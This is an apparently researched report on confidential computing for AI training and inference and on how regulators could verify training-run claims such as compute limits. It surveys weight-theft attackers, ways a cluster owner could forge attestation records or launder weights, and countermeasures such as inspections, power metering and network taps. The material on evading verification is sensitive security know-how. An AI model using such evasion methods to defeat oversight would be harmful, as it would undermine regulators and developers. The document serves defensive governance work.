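The usual reply to physical attacks is that frontier clusters sit in guarded buildings. An intruder who can't reach the servers can't attach anything to their memory. Encryption, in turn, stops many attackers whom guards never see, such as someone using an administrator's stolen password. Each covers some of the other's gaps:

| Attacker | Does encryption with attestation stop them? | Do guards stop them? |
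|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder with an administrator's password | Yes | No |
| Technician who copies a disk or taps an encrypted cable | Yes | Sometimes |
| Intruder who attaches a device to the memory | No | Yes |
| Remote intruder who exploits a flaw in TEE firmware | No | No |
| Operator's management | Only without a physical attack or firmware flaw | No, if it employs the guards |

This makes the combination much stronger than either part alone against ordinary criminals and individual employees. An outsider would have to get past the guards or find a firmware flaw.

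Guards help only if the server is in the guarded building, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that users have to take its location on trust. In several schemes, the organisation that manages a server vouches for it. AMD gives registered cloud providers their own attestation keys, so a report shows which provider runs the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft standard by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), defines a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner.

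Sakurai's design works with Intel, AMD and Arm. The organisation signs a certificate for each CPU's unique identifier, and a verifier checks that it matches the identifier in the attestation report. The check added about 5 milliseconds, so checking 25,000 servers would take about two minutes on one core. This check prevents a thief from passing off a server at home as one in a data centre, even with a key stolen from the home server.

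As with TPM certificates, none of these schemes protects a developer from the organisation that signs. A developer that fears the operator needs its own guards, or at least its own inspectors. In the example with 1,024 servers, suppose the operator has attached devices to 32. If inspectors open 20 random servers a month and always recognise the device, they have a 47% chance of finding at least one tampered server in the first month, and 85% within three months. But an operator that has already extracted a key can remove the device, so the inspectors also have to watch every server that leaves its rack for repair.

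## How far has confidential training been shown to work?

The largest public tests of training in confidential mode used eight GPUs in one server. A frontier run on 100,000 GPUs would use 12,500 times as many. NVIDIA has announced protection for a whole 72-GPU rack, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of it, and no product seems to cover several racks.

| Scale | Can customers use it in December 2026? | Published measurements in confidential mode |
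|---|---|---|
| One GPU | Yes, on Hopper and Blackwell | Inference, and training of small models |
| Eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Yes, on Hopper and Blackwell | Inference, fine-tuning and short training tests |
| 72-GPU rack | Announced, but probably not in general use | None |
| Several racks | No | None |
| 10,000 GPUs or more | No | None |

### One GPU and one server

Inference on one confidential GPU is well established, but the loss in throughput varies widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that confidential mode cut throughput on an H100 by 17.7% for the language model Mistral-7B and by 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Asad and Grunseid reduced the loss to below 1% on a Blackwell GPU by changing the software that schedules requests. The tests used different GPUs and models, so software may not explain the whole gap. Customers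 who install standard software will probably still see losses closer to the larger figures.

Training on a single confidential GPU has received less attention. Lee and colleagues trained small models on a real H100 to check their emulation, but any model that can be trained on one GPU is tiny by current standards.

The first full release of NVIDIA's confidential container software supports eight-GPU Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode and eight-GPU B200 servers. Version 1.1.0 added the B300. A multi-GPU virtual machine has to take every GPU in the server, so a customer who needs four GPUs has to rent eight. The supported processors include AMD's Milan, the generation whose attestation secret Shen and Qin extracted. Neither release lists Rubin GPUs or 72-GPU racks as supported.

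In Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA supports only its own communication library, NCCL, according to its August 2025 release notes. A developer that has written its own library for training would have to replace it. One version of NCCL also slowed applications by up to 10% until NVIDIA fixed it.

Training and fine-tuning run on these servers, but steps took 11 to 48% longer in tests by Asad and Grunseid and by Verma and Drean. Asad and Grunseid reported the time per training step, but did not report training a model to completion. They rebooted between measurements, so their results don't show how a server behaves after weeks of continuous work. They also left out attestation and start-up time, and assumed that confidential mode was secure.

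Eight GPUs are also too slow to train a frontier model. California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Asad and Grunseid measured 550 trillion operations per second in confidential mode, presumably per GPU. At that speed, eight GPUs would need about 720 years to perform 10^26 operations.

### Is the rack mode on Vera Rubin usable yet?

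NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 and its rack-scale confidential mode in January 2026, and partners were due to offer the racks from the second half of that year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

Patrizio (2026) reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that the Vera Rubin racks arrived on time and were in CoreWeave's cloud by 1 October. The first customer to use them, Cognition, which makes a software-engineering agent, started up a cluster in early September and measured up to 4.8 times the inference throughput of an older Grace Blackwell rack. However, a customer can rent and benchmark a rack whose confidential mode is unavailable or switched off.

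The software lags behind the hardware. On 2 November, NVIDIA (2026) wrote that it was "still early days for Vera Rubin". Its engineers had tested the racks with driver R615.23, and it planned official platform support for R620. In one test, an all-reduce between the compute trays of a rack ran at 745 gigabytes per second over NVLink. Repeating that test in confidential mode would be a good first measurement of how the mode performs across a rack, but no such result seems to be public.

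On 21 October, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, its version of confidential computing for dedicated servers, and extended confidential computing to more systems. Sina names the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and two eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors, but not the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA may have left out because it already counts the rack as supported. NVIDIA's product page advertises the 72-GPU security domain and confidential computing on the Rubin platform, but refers customers to a separate list for the exact configurations. TechEDT names 11 cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but doesn't identify any that offer it across a Vera Rubin rack.

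As of early December 2026, the rack mode on Vera Rubin has probably only been announced, though it may be in testing with selected customers. A developer could check by asking a cloud provider for a rack with the mode on and attestation reports for all 72 GPUs.

Confidential mode didn't support Grace Blackwell racks before the October launch. Sina reports that Google Cloud is now extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 racks. It isn't clear how the new mode protects data in the Grace CPUs' memory, or whether a rack's 72 GPUs can work as one confidential machine or only as 18 separate trays of four.

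### Beyond one rack

Nobody seems to have published a test that sends training data between two confidential servers. A likely reason is that the result is predictable and unflattering, because each GPU would exchange data at about a tenth of the network card's speed with GPUDirect RDMA blocked. The price can't be the reason, since renting the two eight-GPU servers it needs for a day costs about $1,150 at $3 per GPU-hour.

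TechEDT reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second on Vera Rubin without using the host's CPU. The encryption presumably starts only once data reaches the network device, so it would not protect data on its way there from the GPU.

There is no evidence that confidential training works at the scale of a frontier cluster. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering papers since October 2025, found no report of a large model pretrained in confidential mode. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The searches didn't cover news reports or company blogs, and a developer might keep such a run secret.

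A developer could have pretrained a large model confidentially without disclosing it, but this is unlikely. Blackwell's eight-GPU confidential mode is only about a year old, and the developer would have had to connect hundreds of servers through the slow path or build its own way around it.

### Why inference came first

A large model can run inside one server but can't be trained there. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, in a format that stores most numbers in 4 bits. At half a byte per weight, the weights take up about 115 gigabytes, which would fit in the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a single B200. A trillion weights would take 500 gigabytes, or three B200s, leaving the server's other five for working memory.

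Training the same model takes far more memory, because the GPUs have to hold everything in its 14-terabyte checkpoint. That would fill 77 B200s, or ten servers, before counting gradients and activations. Today's confidential products can therefore protect a trillion-weight model while it answers questions, but training it would require extending that protection across servers, which they don't yet do.

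Inference is also easier to scale up. To serve more users, a company adds more copies of the same server. Each one attests separately, handles its own requests and doesn't exchange gradients with the others. If one fails, its users send their requests again, whereas a failure in a training run can interrupt thousands of GPUs and force them to restart from a checkpoint. Running ten thousand confidential inference servers would therefore be little evidence that the same number could train one model together.

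This advantage is limited because the fastest inference systems face the same obstacle as training. Many large inference services process prompts on one set of servers and generate answers on another, so they have to move the model's working memory for each conversation, called the KV cache, between the two, usually with RDMA. Asad and Grunseid warn that this is harder in confidential mode, but they didn't measure it. A 10-gigabyte cache would take about a second to leave a GPU through the encrypted path, compared with a tenth of a second through an 800-gigabit network card.

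Confidential mode also slows inference less than training, because inference sends less traffic between the GPUs in a server. Inference also has outside customers who want the protection. A bank that sends documents to someone else's model, for example, may pay more for proof that nobody at the company running it can read them. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding patterns of memory access, reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are all assembling confidential inference systems for production. NVIDIA's product page lists Apple, which uses the GPUs to answer users' requests, and the speech company Deepgram, which protects both its model and its customers' audio. The market is still small. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, only 18% of organisations used confidential computing of any kind in production.

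A training run has no outside customer like this. The secrets are mostly the developer's own, and the developer often owns the data centre or has chosen and negotiated a contract with its operator. Confidential mode would use a tenth or more of the developer's computing power to protect those secrets from a company it already trusts.

Another reason to start with inference is that serving a model can put its weights in more places than training it does. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre where a developer deploys them. A developer may train a model at one or two sites and then copy the weights to dozens of others to serve it. US policy also encourages American companies to build AI data centres in partner countries, where local employees, operators or governments may pose additional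 threats.

This is a good argument for protecting inference first, but not for leaving training unprotected. Once every site that serves the model is confidential, the training cluster becomes the easiest place to steal the same weights. It also holds things the serving sites never receive, such as training data and code.

### What developers and security researchers have asked for

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published in May 2024, called for six security measures, the first of which was trusted computing for AI accelerators. OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine, weights that only an authorised party's GPUs could decrypt, and user data that stayed encrypted until it reached the GPUs processing the request.

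Confidential servers with eight GPUs can now do most of what OpenAI described, given a key broker and software that encrypts requests to an attested server. That description focused on weights and inference data, so a product could meet it in full and still be unable to protect gradients crossing a cluster.

The research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in the same month. The report, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. A developer at the highest level, SL5, should be able to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND recommends using confidential computing to protect weights while they are in use, keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, and giving fewer people access.

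RAND concluded that defending against the most capable attackers would take significantly more investment over several years. The SL5 Task Force has since been working on what a data centre would need to withstand them. Confidential computing can provide only part of this protection, because the most capable states can carry out the sophisticated physical attacks that NVIDIA leaves out of scope.

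Companies' announced plans mostly concern inference. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a study of how to build confidential inference systems. According to Sina, the model developer Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault, its service for running Cohere models. NVIDIA's product page describes Dell and SpaceXAI using confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on business customers' own premises.

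The same page describes AI labs using Confidential Bare Metal to "securely deploy their models". It also mentions protecting training data, but its opening lines are about inference and fine-tuning. No frontier developer seems to have publicly committed to pretraining a model in confidential mode.

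## Could an attested cluster prove what was trained on it?

The hardware in an attested cluster already signs statements about the code it runs, so in principle it could sign statements about a whole training run. A developer could then show a regulator, a competitor or a treaty partner that the run stayed under a compute limit, left out certain data or included a safety step, without handing over the model. Researchers have built this only for small jobs. The party making the claim also often owns the machines, which creates a problem that protecting weights does not have.

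In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Proof of training could be one such tool, since rivals who agreed to slow down would want a way to check on each other.

### One claim, from launch to certificate

A developer might claim that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Suppose the run lasted 90 days on 8,192 B200s in 1,024 servers, and each GPU did 550 trillion operations per second, about what Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode. The run would have used 3.5 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the threshold.

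At launch, the servers attest and the coordinator signs a membership list. The boot image that attestation measures also has to include a recorder, a small program that hashes whatever code, settings and data the training software loads and signs the hashes with the server's key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions two companies working on signed records like this, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab.

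The run then proceeds in segments of 1,000 steps, each ending in a checkpoint. For each segment, the coordinator combines the servers' results into one record containing:

- the hash of the previous record
- the hashes of the checkpoints at the start and end of the segment
- the hashes of the code, settings and data
- the number of operations in the segment, and the total so far

At 20 seconds per step, 90 days is 388,800 steps, which makes 389 records:

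| Record | Starts from | Ends at | Operations in segment | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random weights | Step 1,000 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 9.0 × 10^22 |
| 2 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| 389 | Step 388,000 | Step 388,800 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

Servers will start a segment only from the checkpoint named in the last record. If the developer later edits record 2, its hash will no longer match the one stored in record 3. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links the stages of a model's history in the same way.

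The first record needs special care because the "random weights" could be a model that the developer trained earlier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early, detailed proposal for verifying training rules, would require the developer to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known algorithm. Anyone with the seed could then regenerate the weights and check that they match.

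Someone also has to keep the chain of records. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that an operator could show different histories to different readers, or replay an old one. A developer protecting its own checkpoints can keep the chain itself, but that doesn't help when the developer is the one under suspicion. The regulator should receive the hash of each record as the run proceeds. All 389 hashes take up about 12 kilobytes and reveal nothing about the model.

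### Counting the operations

The simplest count multiplies the number of GPUs by the running time and the chip's top speed. This requires little trust in the developer's code, but it gives only an upper limit. A B200's top speed is about four times the speed these GPUs achieved, so the limit comes to 1.4 × 10^26. The true figure is well under the threshold, but this method can't prove it.

The GPU's performance counters could give a closer figure, but confidential mode turns them off, so the recorder has to calculate the number from the sizes of the matrices the code multiplies. The calculation is accurate only if the recorder sees every program that runs on the GPU.

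At the end of the run, the coordinator issues a certificate. It could contain the hash of the final weights and a statement that the run started from random weights and used fewer than 10^26 operations. It need not include the exact total, which a competitor might find useful. The regulator traces the signature to the chipmakers' certificates, compares the measurements with reference values, and checks that the last record matches the hash it received during the run.

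The certificate describes one set of weights, but the developer might serve a different one. To address this, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, also run the user-facing server in a TEE. The server checks the hash of the weights it loads against the published record and stops if they differ. Companies often serve a compressed version of a model, which has a different hash, so a separate attested program compresses the model and signs a statement linking the two versions.

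### Operations the total could miss

The recorded chain covers the steps that led to the final weights, but a developer may have discarded other work along the way. If an engineer returns from step 82,000 to step 81,000, the abandoned 1,000 steps still used compute. The smaller trial runs that helped choose the settings also used compute. The rule has to specify whether this compute counts.

Adding up the work of many GPUs can also count some of it twice. Suppose GPU A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried a single running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each GPU's monitoring device keeps a separate entry for every GPU whose work could have influenced the data, and sends the whole list with each message. For each GPU, the receiver keeps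 the larger of its own entry and the one it received, so A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. The list for a million GPUs takes about 30 megabytes.

Work done before the run is the harder problem. A developer could train a model in an unrecorded run, hide its weights in a file labelled as training data, and load them into a new run whose operation count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering. They suggest that an auditor inspect incoming data and sign its hash, or that the cluster accept only data that is already months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

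A delay would make some ordinary work harder. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model on text it has just produced, so the records would have to show that this text came from the same run.

### Claims about data and safety steps

To show that a run left out certain data, the record has to identify what the run read. Training software reads a dataset in random order from storage that the TEE doesn't control, so hashing the whole file once at the start isn't enough.

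*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a hash that doesn't depend on the order in which documents are read. If three documents have hashes of 17, 42 and 8, their sum is 67 whichever one the loader reads first. The real scheme uses much larger numbers, so that nobody can find different documents with the same sum. A second attested program can then read the same documents, confirm the sum, and report whether any of them is on a banned list.

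A certificate for a safety test works in a similar way. In *Attestable Audits*, a TEE loads the model, the test code and the test questions, and signs a statement that ties the hashes of all three to the score. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the weights. The statement shows that the test was run and what the score was, but somebody still has to judge whether the test was good.

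### What the prototypes have done

Chantasantitam and colleagues built the most relevant prototype, since it covers pretraining and fine-tuning as well as datasets. It runs on Intel TDX and an H100, and they report less than 11% overhead for common operations. This is presumably in addition to the overhead of confidential mode, because they aimed for low overhead relative to ordinary confidential computing. They checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but left physical attacks and swapped GPUs out of scope.

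The *Atlas* prototype recorded the fine-tuning of two small language models, one of them BERT. It leaves out physical attacks too.

Schnabl and colleagues ran safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each. Their TEE had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It answered 51.4% of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the prices in the paper, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, give a ratio of 48. The 21.7 figure matches the price of the same CPU work without a TEE. A version on confidential GPUs would be far cheaper, and Schnabl and colleagues guess that the overhead could be as small as five times.

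None of these prototypes appears to have covered a training run across several servers. Even if one did, it would still have to use the slow path between confidential servers.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

A hash proves that a particular program ran, but not what the program does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "training" code that skips the training and overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data, and every signature on that run would be valid.

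Someone therefore has to read the code, and training code changes constantly. One answer is to keep the recorder small, fixed and isolated from the training code, so that auditors review it only once. Another is to let developers use the GPUs only through a software library with a limited set of operations that the recorder can interpret. The regulator could also run its own checking program in a TEE, where the program reads the code and outputs only "pass" or "fail". That protects the developer's secrets, but a clever developer may still write code that passes when it should fail.

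The certificate also covers only the machines that signed it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that a country could do forbidden research on a secret cluster, then use the results in a larger run on monitored machines. Finding secret clusters is a job for intelligence agencies and people who track chip sales.

A developer could also hide a second run on the same cluster by never showing that run's certificate. One defence is to require certificates that account for all the GPU time. The 8,192 GPUs were available for 737,280 GPU-days. If the certificates cover only 500,000, the developer has to explain the rest, which is enough for another 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues also suggest that each chip keep a count of the certificates it has issued, or slow down unless it regularly receives confirmation that someone has seen them.

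Labels on data are no more reliable than labels on code. A signed record can show that a run read a file called "books", but the file might contain text that a banned model wrote. Inspectors could run AI-text detectors on a sample, but according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, even defining a forbidden improvement to the data would probably be difficult.

### When the owner is the suspect

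Confidential computing normally protects a developer from an operator. If a developer with its own data centre uses it to prove a claim, the system must instead guard against the developer, who has physical access to the hardware.

The developer is the party being checked, and it controls several of the safeguards. It employs the guards who keep outsiders from attaching devices to the servers. It usually runs the coordinator and the key broker, writes the list of approved hardware and decides which reference values to accept. A regulator can't rely on any of these unless it controls them or can check them independently.

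The owner also has more time and better access than a thief. It can buy spare servers, ruin dozens of them while learning how to extract a key, and then carry out the attack during a scheduled repair. With a stolen attestation key, it can sign any record it likes. The main limit on a dishonest cloud provider is the need to avoid being noticed by the developer, and the owner does not have that limit.

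Forging a claim can require breaking into fewer machines than stealing a model. In the earlier example, an operator had to break into 32 servers to get every shard of the trillion-weight model. If the regulator sees only the coordinator's final certificate, the owner can forge it by breaking into the coordinator alone.

The regulator can make this harder by collecting the records from every server. The whole run would produce about 398,000 signatures, which one CPU core could check in under seven minutes at a millisecond each. The owner would then need to falsify the records of all 1,024 servers consistently, because the records of any server left out would show the true number of steps. A flaw shared by all the servers would still be enough to do this.

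Encryption can also hide the owner's tampering from the regulator. An owner who finds a way into the TEE can see and change everything inside it, while anyone outside still sees only ciphertext and valid signatures.

Attestation also depends on trusting the chipmaker. A cloud customer can reasonably assume that NVIDIA and Intel don't want to help a thief. In an agreement between the US and China, one side would have to trust chips designed by a company in the other country, along with the keys that company uses to sign firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest taking random chips apart and comparing the layers with the published design. This would be slow and expensive, and chipmakers would have to disclose much more than they do now. Replacing chips that turned out to have a hardware flaw would be even more expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

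### Catching the owner afterwards

Shavit argues that the regulator only needs to make cheating likely to be detected, not impossible. He assumes a "covert adversary", one that will cheat only if it can still appear to comply.

In his design, firmware on each chip stops at random moments, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and keeps a hash of the copy where the owner can't change it. The moments have to be random, or the owner would swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner must then produce a training history that leads to the hashed weights.

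The number of chips to inspect depends on how many the forbidden run used. If the run lasts as long as the gap between inspections,

chips to inspect = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q* × (1 − e^(−*fT*)))

where *p* is the chance of catching the run, *q* is the share of the owner's chips that took part, *f* is the number of snapshots each chip takes per day, and *T* is the number of days between inspections. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips, uses 8,192 of them for a forbidden run, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days. Inspecting 29 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding one that took part. If the owner used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to check 242.

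Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which does similar work for nuclear material, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. But the 10 million figure may already be too low, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. The number of inspections grows with the number of chips.

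Shavit's argument assumes that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. That assumption looks weaker since the 2025 attacks on server memory, which leave the chip unmarked. Inspectors would need seals on the whole server, and someone would have to watch each time a technician broke one. In a cluster where one tray fails every hour, that means 24 supervised repairs a day.

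### Adding hardware built for the purpose

Today's chips were designed for speed, and their requirements did not include proving anything to distrustful foreign parties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a three-part report commissioned by the UK research agency ARIA, proposes a separate security system, or flexHEG, for each accelerator. A "guarantee processor" monitors what the accelerator does and signs statements about it, and a sealed enclosure protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

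The guarantee processor can be small, slow and open for anyone to inspect, because it doesn't do the training. In the preferred design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, which also controls the encryption keys. It can then identify which machines are working together without relying on the accelerator to report them. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card could do this job, which would let other companies add it to existing servers.

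One kind of enclosure shows evidence of tampering, which is enough to check claims about the past if inspectors visit. Another kind responds to tampering by wiping its keys or destroying the chip, perhaps with a burst of high voltage. A developer needs the second kind to make a believable promise about the future, because an owner who no longer cared about being caught could cut open the first.

Sealed enclosures, large or small, are hard to build around a GPU that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, because the cooling has to pass through the seal. A large sealed unit can't be opened for repairs, and a small one has to fit each model of chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that state-backed attackers could probably get through even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

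The report's goal was to have the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chipmakers had to build it into the chips, those chips would replace the old ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work began. The one prototype they describe measures power use.

### Checking without trusting the owner's chips

Other methods avoid the owner's hardware altogether, or at least the parts that are hardest to trust.

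**Recomputation.** The regulator picks a few segments, loads the starting checkpoint of each on a cluster that both sides trust, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A match shows that the declared training produces the declared weights. This check is weak against a developer who joins parts of two different runs and presents them as one. Only the segment at the join is false, so a regulator who repeats four of the 389 segments has about a 1% chance of picking it. It works better to run a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

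Recomputation also has to tolerate small random differences between runs, and a cheater can hide changes within that tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how to remove the need for this tolerance when checking a finished model's answers, but training on thousands of GPUs is harder to repeat exactly.

Two recent designs combine recomputation with a TEE. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets fine-tuning run at full speed on ordinary GPUs while the system records hashes, and a CPU's TEE recomputes sampled blocks on request. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model's state inside the CPU's TEE and sends the heavy arithmetic to an untrusted GPU, then spot-checks the results. Neither needs a confidential GPU, but an owner who can break the CPU's TEE can cheat both.

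**Network taps.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The owner keeps the original data, and the regulator later asks for random pieces of it. Checking 3,200 random records gives a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand. Passive optical splitters let each side watch the other's part of the device, so no processor has to be trusted by both. The device is still a design. It can't stop a secret training run but would make the results hard to send out, and it fails if someone carries them out on a disk.

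Taps inside the cluster would capture more traffic, but a single 800-gigabit-per-second link can fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so they could store only samples of it. They also conflict with confidential computing, because a tap on an encrypted link records ciphertext. To make the recordings readable, the owner would have to hand over the keys in some controlled way or leave encryption off.

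**Power.** In synchronous training, GPUs alternate between computing and waiting for each other, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the building's supply. The detector caught at least 96% of training runs within five minutes when the owner did not try to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways of hiding that the paper tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. Runs hidden this way evaded detection in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87% of them over a full day. In small-scale tests, this method required 93 to 267% more compute to train the model equally well.

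These results come from simulated runs with cycles of 0.7 to 2 seconds. Meta's 100,000-GPU work had steps of about 20 seconds, so the detector would need testing on slower cycles. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the detector picks up a regular schedule, which some other kinds of computing have too.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, and needs no trusted hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early work on such proofs for training, but says training is much harder to prove than inference. Proving a training run anywhere near frontier scale is not practical.

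| Method | What the regulator has to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records from the cluster | The chipmakers, the TEE firmware and the owner not having opened the machines | Misleading code, other clusters |
| Recomputing sampled steps | A separate cluster that both sides have checked | Runs that the owner never declared |
| Taps on outside links | The taps and a physical watch on the building | Work whose results stay inside |
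| Taps between servers | The taps and the decryption keys | Traffic inside a server |
| Power meter | The meter and its wiring | What the model is, and what data it used |
| Chip inspection | The inspectors and the list of chips | Unlisted chips, tampering that leaves no mark |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography | Other clusters |

A power meter complements signed records, because an owner who forges the records still can't easily change how much electricity the building uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue more generally in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with enough access to data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

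### Should anyone build on today's hardware?

The main argument for starting now is that much of the work will carry over, because it does not depend on which chip signs the result. That work includes writing a recorder, agreeing on what counts as an operation, and learning how to check messy training code. A confidential server with eight GPUs is enough to practise on.

Petrie and Aarne think that TEE-based records from today's hardware could also be sufficient for domestic regulation. A company that attacked its own servers to deceive a regulator would need the help of skilled employees, any of whom might report it, and would risk prosecution. In international agreements, Petrie and Aarne think the records could serve as a stopgap while better hardware is developed.

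The argument against is that a certificate can give false confidence, because its signature looks the same whether the owner is honest or has extracted the key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says workload attestation is better suited to checking single GPUs than frontier runs and still needs research. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both built-in and attached devices until there is much more progress. There is also a political risk, since a system that lets a regulator see what every large cluster is doing could be abused.

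How well each argument holds seems to depend on the setting. A national regulator could accept signed records as one piece of evidence, backed by fines and protection for whistleblowers. Rival governments shouldn't accept them without seals, inspections and a meter that the cluster's owner doesn't control.

Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of their training histories, which they can do without special hardware. A developer that published a hash of its settings and data before a run, and of each checkpoint during it, would be committed to one account of the run. That account could still be false, but the developer would have to invent any false history as the run went along, before knowing which parts someone would later ask to check.
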